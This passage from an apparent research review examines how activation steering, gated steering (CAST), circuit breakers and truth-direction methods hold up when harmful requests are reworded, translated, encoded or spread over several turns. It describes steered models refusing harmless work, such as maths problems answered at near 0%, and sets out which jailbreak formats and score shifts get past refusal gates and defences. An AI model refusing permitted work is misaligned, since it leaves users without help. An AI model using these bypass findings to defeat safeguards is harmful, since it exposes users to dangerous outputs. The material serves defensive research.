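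This is the clearest case of an intervention that passes its test in the plain format and fails in another. The plain test was also easy to pass, because Goyal and Daumé chose the steering strength that best separated compliance with alarming requests from compliance with harmful ones, and both kinds were plainly worded. The examples of proper refusals hardly helped the mean-difference vector. Without them, the loss under jailbreaks was still 28 points on Llama-3.1-8B and rose from 16 to 17 points on Qwen.

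The proposed explanation is based on activations at the last token, where harmful requests with a jailbreak in front were much closer to harmless requests than plain harmful requests were. Suppose a model refuses any request with a refusal score above 0, and steering subtracts 2 from every score.

| Request | Score before | Score after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 5 | 3 | Still refused |
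| Prop knife for a play | 1 | −1 | Now answered, as intended |
| Harmful request in a jailbreak | 1.5 | −0.5 | Now answered |

Any uniform steering strong enough to stop the model from refusing the prop-knife question also stops it from refusing disguised requests that scored only slightly higher. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because it reduces many dimensions to one score and Goyal and Daumé looked at only two of those dimensions.

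They also report that the methods with the largest gains in usefulness tend to lose the most safety, though this holds only loosely. Llama-3.2-3B gained the most on alarming requests, yet its losses under jailbreaks were among the smallest, probably because the unsteered model already resisted most of them.

Much of the failure comes from the jailbreaks themselves, which lower unsteered Llama-3.1-8B's score from 0.97 to 0.55. Steering then roughly halves that score. The experiment did not test a harmless wrapper of similar length, so it cannot separate the effect of a jailbreak's content from that of a long text in front of the request. The figures average over 25 jailbreaks, so they understate the worst case.

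### Following the passage, even when it is irrelevant

Goyal and Daumé found the same pattern in a task unrelated to refusal. Models that answer questions from a supplied passage sometimes ignore it and rely on what they learned in training. The researchers steered models towards the passage, using questions whose passages contradict the model's own knowledge. They then tested the steered models on questions with either no passage or a distractor, which is a passage on the same topic that doesn't answer the question. For example, the distractor for a question about who won the 1994 college basketball championship names the 1996 winner.

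| Model | Gives the passage's answer | Correct with no passage | Correct with a distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.35 → 0.52 | 0.49 → 0.48 | 0.46 → 0.25 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.55 → 0.80 | 0.42 → 0.40 | 0.25 → 0.04 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.52 → 0.62 | 0.32 → 0.27 | 0.22 → 0.04 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.55 → 0.69 | 0.18 → 0.20 | 0.14 → 0.01 |

These results are again for the mean-difference method, and the other four methods behaved similarly. Steering made models better at using a relevant passage and left their own knowledge mostly intact. But irrelevant passages misled the steered models far more often, and three of the four models gave almost no correct answers when shown one.

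The measure counts only exact matches with the correct answer, so it does not show how often a wrong answer came from the distractor. The distractor was probably the source, since accuracy without a passage barely changed. As in the refusal experiment, the vector seems to encode a broader rule than its designers intended. They wanted the model to trust the passage when the passage answers the question, but the training examples were equally consistent with always trusting it.

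### Vectors for unrelated traits

A developer can unintentionally weaken refusal by steering a model for another trait. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) built mean-difference vectors for traits such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness, and added them to six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They then gave each model 100 harmful requests in three forms: plain, with an instruction not to use typical refusal language, and with an instruction to begin the reply with a fixed sentence.

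The vectors raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded by as much as 57 percentage points and lowered it by as much as 50. Testing only plain requests would have missed most of this effect on average. For Qwen 14B, the average absolute change across all traits and strengths was 3.3 points on plain requests, 15.6 with refusal language forbidden and 20.6 with a set opening.

The amplification was strong in the Qwen models with 7 billion parameters or more, but not in Gemma 7B, where the averages were 4.2, 4.3 and 5.6 points. Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are more exposed. Within the Qwen family, this holds for the step from 3 to 14 billion parameters, but the 32-billion model moved less than the 14-billion one under the set opening.

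The likely cause is overlap with the refusal direction. Vectors for sycophancy and self-awareness pointed partly against it and made attacks easier, while a vector for coordinating with other AI systems pointed partly along it and made attacks harder. In five of the six models, the cosine similarity between a trait vector and the refusal direction accounted for at least 85% of the variation in the vectors' effect on attack success with the set opening. There was no such relationship in the smallest model. The overlap also affected responses to harmless requests. An anti-LGBTQ vector, which lay along the refusal direction, sharply increased needless refusals.

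If overlap were the whole cause, removing it should solve the problem. Li and colleagues removed it from each vector v, with r̂ as the refusal direction scaled to length 1:

v⊥ = v − (v · r̂) r̂

The corrected vector has no component along r̂, yet the average change in attack success shrank by only 15% to 25% in the larger models and by 11% in the smallest. Overlap with r̂ therefore predicts the damage very well, but removing the overlap prevents only a small part of the damage. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal may depend on several directions, of which r̂ is only one, or that later layers may rebuild the component the correction removed. A cosine check is useful for spotting a risky vector, but the correction does not make the vector safe.

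### How the model learned to refuse

The effect of refusal steering also depends on how the model was trained. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) used three methods to train each of three base models to refuse. One method, supervised fine-tuning, has the model imitate good answers. Another is a reasoning version of supervised fine-tuning, which adds a written argument for why a request is safe or harmful. The third, a preference-training method called ORPO, shows the model a good and a bad answer to the same request.

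The tests used 2,000 requests from WildJailbreak, a collection of disguised harmful requests, and 420 from StrongREJECT, in seven classes of 60. One class is plain, four add framing such as role-play or an encyclopaedia article, and two encode the text by removing the vowels or shifting the letters. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded and, in the last column, the percentage of harmless requests refused.

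| Model and training | WildJailbreak | StrongREJECT | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation | 47.8 | 34.3 | 59.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reasoning | 45.3 | 6.7 | 42.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, preference | 21.8 | 1.2 | 34.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B, imitation | 44.2 | 31.0 | 36.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B, reasoning | 38.6 | 7.9 | 0.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B, preference | 3.4 | 0.0 | 31.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, imitation | 35.3 | 7.4 | 62.4 |
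| Qwen3-8B, reasoning | 36.6 | 4.3 | 24.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, preference | 18.8 | 3.8 | 32.0 |

The results depend on the test set as much as on the training. Reasoning cut Llama's failure rate from 34.3% to 6.7% on StrongREJECT, but only from 47.8% to 45.3% on WildJailbreak. Testing on StrongREJECT alone would suggest that reasoning had nearly solved the problem of disguised requests.

Preference training looks strongest, but part of its advantage may come from using more safety examples. It used 11,179 prompts matched from the safety data, while the other two methods used 20,000 prompts, of which 4,000 were safety prompts.

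Results across the seven classes show that different models are vulnerable to different format changes. After imitation training, role-play succeeded on 65% of requests to Llama, and framing attacks succeeded on roughly 50% to 60% of requests to Gemma. Qwen resisted framing better but was vulnerable to encoding. Even after preference training, 18.3% of requests written without vowels succeeded. These figures are rough because each class had only 60 requests.

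Nguyen and colleagues then added the refusal direction, computed from plain requests, while the models answered 250 WildJailbreak prompts. This directly tests whether a direction found in one format works in another. For most of the models below, they added it at the layers where harmful and harmless requests were furthest apart relative to the size of the activations. They also used MMLU, a test of general knowledge, to detect damage to the model.

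| Model and training | Successful attacks (%), α = 0 → 20 | MMLU accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, imitation | 43.2 → 35.2 | 52.5 → 53.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B, reasoning | 36.0 → 17.2 | 43.0 → 42.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B, preference | 3.2 → 2.8 | 45.0 → 47.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, imitation | 32.8 → 5.6 | 59.0 → 30.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning | 32.4 → 30.8 | 64.5 → 59.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, preference | 16.4 → 7.6 | 49.5 → 34.0 |

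A steering direction derived from plain requests can clearly strengthen refusal of disguised ones, but how much it helps varies widely. For Qwen with imitation training, half strength cut the attack success rate to 15.6% with no loss on MMLU, but full strength halved the MMLU score. The method did more damage to Llama, whose MMLU accuracy with imitation training fell from 35.5% to zero at α = 10. The choice of layer also mattered. Qwen with preference training did about as well when steered at later layers, where attack success fell from 18.8% to 8.4% and the MMLU score held.

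Steering a single attention head with ITI had little effect on Gemma. It could make Llama repeat one word endlessly, and a check for stock phrases might count that output as a refusal.

Nguyen and colleagues do not report how many harmless requests the models refused when steered towards refusal, so some of the gain may come from the models refusing more requests of every kind. Each steering result also comes from a single run. In a separate check, two runs of the same Gemma model gave different verdicts on 18 of 256 harmless prompts (7%), so a change of a few percentage points is weak evidence of an effect.

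For Qwen with imitation training, steering away from refusal cut needless refusals from 63.6% to 44.0% but raised successful attacks from 31.2% to 39.6%, which fits Goyal and Daumé's finding. For Gemma with preference training, needless refusals fell from 31.6% to 20.4%, while successful attacks rose only from 3.2% to 4.0%. The loss of safety that Goyal and Daumé measured is therefore common but not inevitable, and a model that already resists most attacks may be able to refuse less without becoming much less safe.

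### Other languages

Translation replaces nearly every token of a request but leaves the template markers unchanged. Wang and colleagues reported in 2025 that refusal directions from different languages are nearly parallel, and that a direction from one safety-trained language works in the others. Ivanova (2026) points out in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* that only one of the 14 languages in that study, Yoruba, clearly lacked digital text and tools. Ivanova repeated the work with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik on one model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct.

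The unsteered model complied with 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. The Belarusian refusal direction was closely aligned with the English one. At layer 30, where Ivanova had extracted the English direction, the Bashkir direction was almost orthogonal to it (cosine similarity of about −0.01). Bashkir did have a signal resembling the English one, but it peaked later, at about layers 35 to 40, while the signal in Tajik peaked earlier, at about layers 20 to 25.

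Adding the English direction lowered compliance with harmful requests from 24% to 1% in Belarusian, from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. It prevented about half of the harmful answers in Bashkir, even though harmful and harmless Bashkir requests hardly differ along that direction at layer 30. This fits the mechanism that Cheng and colleagues describe, in which the added vector affects later layers in much the same way whatever the input. But a system that measured the direction at layer 30 to detect harmful Bashkir requests would have almost no signal to use.

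Directions taken from the other languages were less consistent. Ivanova concludes that the Bashkir and Tajik directions do not reliably control refusal in any language. The figures for Bashkir support this better than those for Tajik, since erasing the Tajik direction raised compliance in Belarusian from 25% to 72%. If a model complies with about nine in ten harmful requests in a language, the average activation for those requests probably contains little refusal, which could also explain weak directions from these languages.

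Translation quality is the main uncertainty. Ivanova machine-translated the prompts, checked them using knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi, and was least confident in the Bashkir. If some Bashkir prompts were garbled, the model may have failed to recognise the harm because it didn't understand the request. Protection for Bashkir speakers is weak either way, but the remedy would be different.

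### Reasoning before the answer, and longer dialogues

In an ordinary chat model, the template tokens after the user's text come immediately before the answer. In a reasoning model, they come before the reasoning, and the answer starts after a later marker that closes the reasoning. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) extracted refusal directions at both places in one reasoning model in *Beyond a Single Direction*. Steering against refusal had a limited effect when they kept the original reasoning, and a much larger one when the model could write new reasoning under steering. The written reasoning therefore carried part of the refusal, and a direction extracted before it captures only the model's first assessment of the request.

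Reading the activation at the later marker solves one problem but creates another, because the activation there reflects both the request and the sentences or pages of reasoning the model has written. Two wordings of a request can lead to different reasoning, so differences that were small at the earlier marker may have grown by the later one. The reasoning can also misclassify a disguised request. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, Llama's reasoning classifies a disguised request for misinformation as merely creative writing and therefore safe, and the model complies.

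In their steering experiments, the Gemma model trained to reason responded best of the Gemma models to the refusal direction, but the corresponding Qwen model hardly responded. These results therefore do not show how reasoning models respond in general.

Longer dialogues raise a similar difficulty. The refusal direction is usually computed from single requests, but by the fifth turn, activations at the closing template tokens depend on the whole conversation. A harmful request after four friendly turns may therefore start from a different activation than the same request alone. None of the refusal studies above tested this, and none tested rewording alone, without wrappers, encoding or translation. The closest evidence comes from Nguyen and colleagues, who resampled the harmful and harmless prompts used to extract their directions. The new directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with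 the originals, except in the early and middle layers of trained Qwen models, where it was 0.7 to 0.8. The direction therefore does not depend much on which plain requests a developer picks, but this result does not show how well it fits requests in a different style.

### One direction or several

If a single direction controls refusal, rewording a harmful request affects refusal only when it moves the request along that direction. A developer could then measure each wording's position along the direction to predict which wordings the model will fail to refuse. Adding enough of the direction would make the model refuse all of them, but it would also make the model refuse more harmless requests.

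If refusal depends on several directions, a rewording can weaken it without changing that number. The 11 refusal directions in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* typically have cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6. They cover refusals of requests that are harmful, lack information or assume the model has a body. A role-play frame could plausibly move a harmful request towards one of the other kinds, and a direction computed from plain harmful requests would then partly miss it.

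The evidence on adding a direction favours something close to the single-direction account. In Gemma, adding any of the 11 directions raised refusal to at least 92% on harmful requests and at least 93% on harmless ones. The directions differed mainly in the style of refusal they produced, which ranged from moral objection to confusion. Splitting the activations into simpler components revealed a small core common to all kinds of refusal and many components specific to a style or subject. Cheng and colleagues likewise found that steering vectors with cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42 acted through largely the same internal connections, with an overlap of around 90% or more.

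Several directions describe refusal better than one when the goal is to measure it or remove it from another vector. If one direction were enough, the correction that Li and colleagues applied should have removed more than a quarter of the damage, unless later layers rebuilt what it took out. Ivanova also found the signal at different layers in different languages. So adding the refusal direction should carry over to a new wording better than measuring it does. But steering that makes the model refuse nearly everything survives rewording trivially, and a useful system has to decide which requests to steer.

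Drawing the examples from more varied sources may help with that. Erasing a direction averaged over all 11 kinds of refusal stopped 70% to 87% of the refusals in a mixed test, depending on the model. In Gemma, no direction from a single kind stopped more than about 14%. But these results cover different kinds of refusal, and none of these studies tested whether a direction built from many wordings of the same requests covers new wordings equally well.

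## Gated steering and defences trained into a model's representations

Gated steering adds the refusal vector only when a check on the model's activations marks the request as harmful, so rewording the request can make either the check or the vector fail. Other developers use no check and instead retrain the model in advance so that harmful text disrupts its activations.

### How the gate works

*Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) introduced the standard method, CAST. It uses the refusal vector v and a condition vector c, which represents the kind of prompt that should trigger a refusal. It processes each request in four steps.

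1. The model processes the prompt up to a chosen layer, where the system reads the activation h.
2. The system computes a similarity s between h and c. Apart from a small adjustment, s is the cosine of the angle between them, ignoring its sign.
3. The system compares s with a threshold θ.
4. If s is on the harmful side of θ, the system adds αv at the steering layers for the whole reply. If not, the model runs unchanged.

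Gated steering can be written as h' = h + g·αv, where g is 1 if the gate opens and 0 otherwise. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) points out that the check runs only while the model is processing the prompt. If the gate misses a request, nothing later in the reply can open it.

Lee and colleagues built the vector c from 4,050 machine-written harmful prompts and an equal number of harmless instructions. They then ran a search to choose the layer, the threshold and which side of the threshold counts as harmful. With the gate in place, Hermes 2 Pro refused 83.3% of harmful test prompts, up from 19.3%, and 2.4% of harmless ones, up from 1.0%. The harmful test prompts came from the collection whose categories had guided the training prompts, so the test covered kinds of harm already represented in training.

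The gate can open for harmless text of an unfamiliar kind. *AlphaSteer* (2025) reports that models with CAST scored 0% on two sets of maths problems because the gate treated the problems as harmful and the models refused to answer. In a separate replication, *ALTSTEER* (Kwon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on school maths problems fell from 74.6% to 0.4% with CAST. This may be partly because the gate opens when similarity is low. For Hermes 2 Pro, it opened when the similarity was below 0.048, and *AlphaSteer* describes the same kind of rule for Llama. Such a gate can open for any text that doesn't resemble the examples used to derive c, whether or not the text is harmful.

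### Two points of failure

Steering protects against a harmful request only if the gate opens and the vector then produces a refusal. If the gate opens for 93% of plain requests but 70% of reformatted ones, and the vector then produces a refusal 95% of the time for either format, steering stops about 88% of plain requests and 67% of reformatted ones.

| | Plain | Reformatted |
|---|---|---|
| Gate opens | 93% | 70% |
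| Vector works once the gate is open | 95% | 95% |
| Protected by steering | 0.93 × 0.95 ≈ 88% | 0.70 × 0.95 ≈ 67% |

The share of unprotected requests nearly triples, from 12% to 33%, even though the vector works as well as before. A stronger vector would hardly help, because steering can protect at most the 70% of requests that open the gate. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) found a limit of this kind when using CAST to reduce toxic text. With a strict gate, raising the steering strength made little difference because the system did not apply steering in most cases.

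The model may still refuse some of the requests that the gate misses. If it refuses 40% of them, the totals rise to about 91% and 79%. A single refusal rate combines how often the gate opens, how often the vector works once it has opened, and how often the model refuses without steering, so a test of gated steering should report each separately.

Later methods soften the gate. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* scales the vector by a probe's output, so a request that scores 0.4 instead of 0.6 still gets some steering, whereas a hard gate with a threshold of 0.5 would give it none. *GAPS* (2026) uses a separate gate for each number in the activation. *AlphaSteer* has no explicit gate and instead multiplies the activation by a learned matrix, which adds almost no steering to activations like those of its harmless training examples and pushes activations like those of its harmful examples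 towards refusal. These designs respond less abruptly to small changes in the activation, but they still depend on how closely a reworded request resembles the training examples.

### Collateral damage around a repaired request

*PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) tested steering as a repair for specific failures. It used 50 harmful requests per model that the model had answered, each with 29 variations written by a language model. Nineteen variations keep the harmful purpose: ten paraphrases, two translations (French and Spanish), three changes of punctuation, one of letter case and three with spelling or grammar mistakes. The other ten are harmless. Five of these keep the original request's layout, and five reuse its alarming words. If the original asked how to pick a stranger's lock, a variation of the first kind might ask how to oil a lock, and one of the second kind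 might ask why some locks resist picking.

They compared unconditional steering with CAST, using the same refusal vector at the same strength, and with two newer methods, AlphaSteer and AdaSteer. AdaSteer calculates the strength of two steering directions separately for each prompt. In each cell below, the first number is the percentage of harmful prompts refused (the original and its 19 variants), and the second is the percentage of harmless variations answered.

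| Model | Unsteered | Unconditional | CAST | AdaSteer | AlphaSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.1 / 98.6 | 95.6 / 66.8 | 82.5 / 82.4 | 87.9 / 84.4 | 92.5 / 94.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 32.2 / 99.2 | 89.9 / 63.2 | 67.5 / 91.4 | 77.2 / 96.0 | 73.2 / 95.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.2 / 97.1 | 88.4 / 47.8 | 81.5 / 70.8 | 88.5 / 65.3 | 87.7 / 73.8 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 18.2 / 98.8 | 87.1 / 28.4 | 58.5 / 76.8 | 87.6 / 86.7 | 65.8 / 94.8 |
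| Llama-4-Scout | 18.0 / 98.6 | 62.5 / 94.5 | 44.6 / 94.6 | 73.6 / 84.2 | 79.7 / 74.8 |

Unconditional steering stopped Gemma from answering more than two thirds of the harmless variations. The gate prevented much of this damage, but CAST kept only 58% to 88% of unconditional steering's increase in refusals of harmful requests, depending on the model. On Llama-4-Scout, the largest model, CAST refused harmful requests 18 points less often than unconditional steering did and answered almost no more harmless ones. Most of the lost refusals probably came from harmful requests that the gate missed, but CAST may also have steered fewer layers, because it can steer only after the layer where it checks the condition.

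With CAST, Llama-3.1-8B lost only 0.07 points on MMLU, a general knowledge test, but the share of harmless variations it answered fell by 26 points, so MMLU alone would not have revealed the damage. In the other studies, performance on maths problems collapsed with CAST. The benchmarks differ, and Canesse and colleagues tuned their gate on prompts that included harmless look-alikes, which may have made it more selective. Most of the harmless prompts that Llama stopped answering with CAST had the same layout as a harmful request, while Gemma's losses came more from prompts that shared words with one.

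The test is limited evidence about rewording for three reasons. The scores combine paraphrases, translations and typos, so a method could fail on every translation and still score well. The scores are also averages, so 82.5% means the model failed to refuse an average of 3.5 of the 20 forms of a request, and an attacker needs only one form that works. Finally, Canesse and colleagues tuned the methods on separate prompts with the same kinds of variation, so the results do not show how a gate handles a format its developers never considered.

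When a second language model wrote the variations, the overall ranking of methods stayed the same. But CAST's score on harmless prompts fell by about 10 points on both Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma, more than any other method's. Changing which model writes the test prompts can therefore noticeably change how often CAST's gate opens by mistake.

### A gate in a two-turn dialogue

Kwon and colleagues proposed a different gate. It computes the cosine similarity between the last token's activation and the refusal direction at every layer, averages the results, and opens if the average is above zero. Their main aim was to add safe alternatives to bare refusals.

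To test the gate in a dialogue, they put a harmless question on a related topic, along with the model's answer, before each of 200 harmful requests. On Llama-3.1-8B, the gate opened for 93.0% of the requests when they were sent alone and 89.5% when they were part of a dialogue, a net loss of seven requests. The rate fell from 94% to 88% on one of the two collections of requests and from 92% to 91% on the other.

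This is mildly reassuring, but a single harmless turn tests very little. The harmful request still appears in its original words, immediately before the point the gate reads. In a more realistic attack, the user approaches the goal gradually, and no single message needs to look harmful. The test also measured only whether the gate opened, not whether the steered reply was safe or whether the gate opened more often in harmless dialogues.

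Another of their experiments suggests that the gate is sensitive to small changes in its scores. Raising the threshold by 0.1 catches the same requests as lowering every score by 0.1. With the threshold at 0, 0.1 and 0.2, the gate caught 76.5%, 67.4% and 56.3% of harmful requests on Llama, and 80.6%, 59.3% and 1.0% on Qwen2.5-7B. A change of format that lowered every score by 0.2 would therefore make Qwen's gate miss almost all harmful requests. The experiment does not show whether any ordinary format lowers the scores that much.

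A gate based on the refusal direction can also fail on the same requests that get past the model's own refusal behaviour. Goyal and Daumé saw activations shift towards harmless ones under jailbreaks, which would make the model more likely to comply and the gate less likely to open.

### Changing the model before it runs

Circuit breakers and latent adversarial training are training methods. Developers change the model's weights once, in advance, rather than checking requests with a gate or adding a vector at run time. Like steering, these methods target activations, and their designers hope this will protect against attacks that never appeared in training.

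Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, used two sets of training examples. On harmful examples, they minimised

loss = max(0, cosine(original activation, new activation)).

This pushes the new activation to a right angle with the original model's, so the model can no longer use it to continue the harmful text, and the output may turn into gibberish. On ordinary examples, a second loss preserves the model's normal abilities by penalising any distance between the old and new activations. For models that already refused well, Zou and colleagues removed the harmful requests from the training examples and kept only the harmful replies. The defence should then respond to what the model is writing, however the user asked for it, which is why they call the method "attack-agnostic".

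Latent adversarial training trains a model to withstand disturbances in its own activations. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024), an optimiser first searches for a small shift in the prompt's activations that makes the model produce a given harmful reply. Training then adjusts the weights so that the model refuses despite the shift, and the two steps repeat many times. If a rewording moves the activations in a similar way, the model should refuse the reworded request too.

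### Results by format

Zou and colleagues report the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded before and after they added circuit breakers.

| Form of the request | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 12.4 → 1.2 | 57.8 → 4.9 |
| Other languages | 19.3 → 3.5 | 34.1 → 7.3 |
| Rewritten repeatedly by an attacking model | 18.7 → 7.5 | 69.5 → 23.3 |
| First words of the reply supplied by the attacker | 84.9 → 3.3 | 95.0 → 4.9 |
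| Optimised string added | 44.5 → 2.5 | 88.7 → 11.2 |
| Average of all ten tests | 38.1 → 3.8 | 76.7 → 9.8 |

The defence worked in formats it was not trained on. Requests in other languages succeeded only slightly more often than plain ones. Adaptive rewriting was the most successful form in the table against both protected models, and almost a quarter of the rewritten requests succeeded on Mistral.

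Latent adversarial training also helped against rewriting. The same kind of attack succeeded on 8.9% of requests to the original Llama-3-8B, 14.3% after ordinary refusal training and 3.3% after latent adversarial training. The improvement can't be attributed to the latent part alone, because Sheshadri and colleagues combined it with similar training on the model's input vectors. They could still find working jailbreaks by hand, and none of their six tests used translated requests or multi-turn conversations.

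Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, argue that this kind of training is too narrow. Each training step uses only one shift, which usually leads to one fixed harmful reply, whereas real jailbreaks produce varied outputs such as role-play, code and other languages. Their version trains against several shifts at once, using a search that rewards shifts for having different effects on the model's later layers. They report that this improves resistance to jailbreaks.

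Later tests of circuit breakers were less favourable. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (2024) mentions that outside testers got past the defence by changing the spacing of harmful text, and concludes that the original results may overestimate its robustness. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024), people attacking four defences over several turns succeeded much more often than six automated attacks did.

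*A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues, 2025) tested circuit breakers against an automated attack that starts with innocent questions and builds on the model's own answers. The attack made 20 attempts at each of ten harmful goals, with up to ten turns per attempt. It succeeded in 64.2% of attempts on the original Llama-3-8B and 54.2% on the version with circuit breakers, so the defence removed only about a sixth of the successes. The effect varied by goal, with success falling from 55.6% to 7.1% for one and rising from 52.9% to 62.5% for another. These rates can't be compared exactly with the 3.8% average that Zou and colleagues reported, because that figure comes from different requests and a different scoring method.

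### Do different wordings reach the same region?

The argument for defences that act on activations is that rewording a harmful request doesn't change the underlying harmful processing. This holds only if different wordings lead to the same region of activation space, or at least to regions that the defence covers.

Some evidence supports this. Circuit breakers worked well on requests in other languages. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2026) studied Llama-3.1-8B on tasks such as translation and sentiment analysis. It concluded that one direction captures the refusal of harmful requests whatever the task, and erasing that direction cut such refusals from 68% to 20%. However, the paper's examples of harmful requests are direct instructions and requests to rephrase harmful text, a narrower range than that conclusion suggests.

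Bullwinkel and colleagues found that a harmful reply's activations depended on the content of the earlier conversation but hardly on its dialogue format. They took the final harmful reply from each of five successful attacks, kept its words fixed, and varied how much of the earlier conversation came before it. They then applied a classifier that could separate harmful from harmless single-turn replies with over 99% accuracy. As they restored more of the conversation, the classifier labelled fewer of the reply's tokens as harmful, usually with a sharp drop as soon as they included one earlier exchange. Pasting the whole conversation into a single user message gave nearly the same result as the real dialogue. The classifier may have picked up some difference other than harmfulness, and the sample was only five attacks, all chosen for their success.

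This also explains how the ALTSTEER gate could do well in its two-turn test while the multi-turn attack succeeded so often. The test put a plainly harmful request after an innocent turn, whereas the attack supplied the context in earlier turns, and its last message could look harmless by itself.

Maskey and colleagues found that the type of task also shapes activations strongly. A simple classifier identified which of five tasks a prompt contained with 80% accuracy at the first layer and 99% by the sixth. Tasks scored 0.45 on a measure of cluster separation that runs from −1 to 1, while wrongly refused and answered prompts within a task scored only 0.17. Much of the difference between tasks in the early layers comes from the fixed instructions that open each task, the kind of surface feature that a wrapper changes.

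The same direction can separate harmful from harmless requests in every format even if scores along it shift between formats. Suppose harmless plain questions score 0 along the refusal direction and harmful ones score 4, while harmless translation requests score −3 and harmful ones score 1. The difference is 4 in both formats, but a gate with its threshold at 2 catches the harmful questions and misses the harmful translation requests. Adding a vector can therefore work in a new format even when a gate does not.

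Maskey and colleagues found that a separate correction for each task eliminated needless refusals and weakened proper refusals less than a single global correction did. But such a system must first recognise the task, and a disguised request can make that step fail too.

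## Truthfulness steering and the stability of truth directions

Developers also use steering to try to make a model's answers more truthful. They look for a truth direction, a direction in the activations that separates true statements from false ones, and add it to the activations during inference. A probe that reads the same direction should also detect errors. Both uses assume that the direction stays much the same when a question is reworded.

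### How ITI works

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) introduced ITI, the best-known method of this kind, in *Inference-Time Intervention*. They had noticed that a probe on LLaMA-7B's activations was about 40 percentage points more accurate than the model's own answers, so the model seemed to hold information it didn't use. Their data came from TruthfulQA, 817 questions that many people get wrong because of common misconceptions.

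ITI acts on attention heads, the units that carry out attention in parallel within each layer. The method has five steps.

1. Pair each question with its true and false answers, which gives 5,918 pairs. Run the model on every pair and record each head's output at the last token.
2. Train a linear probe on each head's outputs to tell true pairs from false ones, and measure its accuracy on pairs held back from training. The best head reached 83.3%, while many did no better than chance.
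3. Keep the K heads with the most accurate probes and leave the rest alone. Li and colleagues settled on K = 48.
4. For each of these heads, compute a truth direction θ and the standard deviation σ of the head's outputs along it.
5. While the model writes its answer, shift the output of each chosen head at every new token.

If z is a head's normal output, the layer computes

x_next = x + Σ Q(z + ασθ)

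where x is the residual stream, the sum runs over the heads, and Q converts a head's output to the size of the residual stream. For heads outside the top K, θ is zero. The strength α counts standard deviations, and Li and colleagues chose α = 15.

Like other fixed steering methods, ITI adds the same vector however the question is worded. Rewording can only change the activations that the vector is added to, and whether θ still points from false to true there.

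Le and Le used small text edits to attack a version of ITI that steers along the probe's weights. Li and colleagues also tried steering this way, but they got better results with the difference between the mean outputs for true and false pairs, and used that direction in most of their experiments.

### Results on TruthfulQA, in free text and multiple choice

The main TruthfulQA score is the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative ones, because a model could otherwise score perfectly by always replying "I have no comment". ITI doubled this score for Alpaca, an early instruction-tuned model, from 32.5% to 65.1%. The abstract reports these figures as truthfulness, but they are the combined score. For the results in the table, each question was tested with a direction set using only other questions.

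| Model | Combined score in free text (%) | Multiple-choice accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 30.5 → 42.3 | 25.7 → 28.8 |
| Alpaca | 32.5 → 65.1 | 27.8 → 31.9 |
| Vicuna | 51.5 → 74.0 | 33.3 → 38.9 |

ITI's gains were much smaller in multiple choice than in free text. The two scores measure different things, so the gains are not strictly comparable, but a developer who knew only the free-text result would greatly overestimate how much ITI helps in multiple choice. When each method could use only 5% of the questions, putting worked examples in LLaMA-7B's prompt gave a combined score of 49.5%, compared with 43.5% for ITI and 51.4% for the two together.

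Li and colleagues then applied the TruthfulQA directions, with unchanged settings, to three other sets of questions. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions, from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU. These gains show some transfer to new questions, but the experiment didn't test rewordings of the same question.

Later methods mostly try to steer more precisely. *Steering When Necessary* (2025) adjusts the steering strength for each answer, because uniform steering can spoil answers that were already correct. In its multiple-choice tests, adding a mean-difference vector to a whole layer also beat steering ITI's selected heads. *LinEAS* (2025), which learns its interventions jointly across all layers, reports gains of up to almost 5% and 7% on TruthfulQA's two multiple-choice scores. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear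 Optimal Control* (2026) raised Llama-3-8B's combined score by about 17% while keeping over 96% of answers informative. The models and scores differ too much to rank these methods against the original ITI results.

### Separating true from false in altered text

All of these methods need the model to represent true and false statements differently, and Haller and colleagues tested whether that difference survives changes to the text. They used ten models from the OLMo, OLMo-2, Llama and Gemma families, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and four datasets: True-False (simple statements about topics such as cities and animals), MMLU, OpenBookQA and TruthfulQA. They altered the statements with stray punctuation, as well as the typos, inverted word order, negation and translation already mentioned.

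Two of their three methods read the activation at the statement's last token, one with a linear probe and the other with a small neural network. The third, P(True), asks the model whether the statement is true and compares the probabilities of the two answers.

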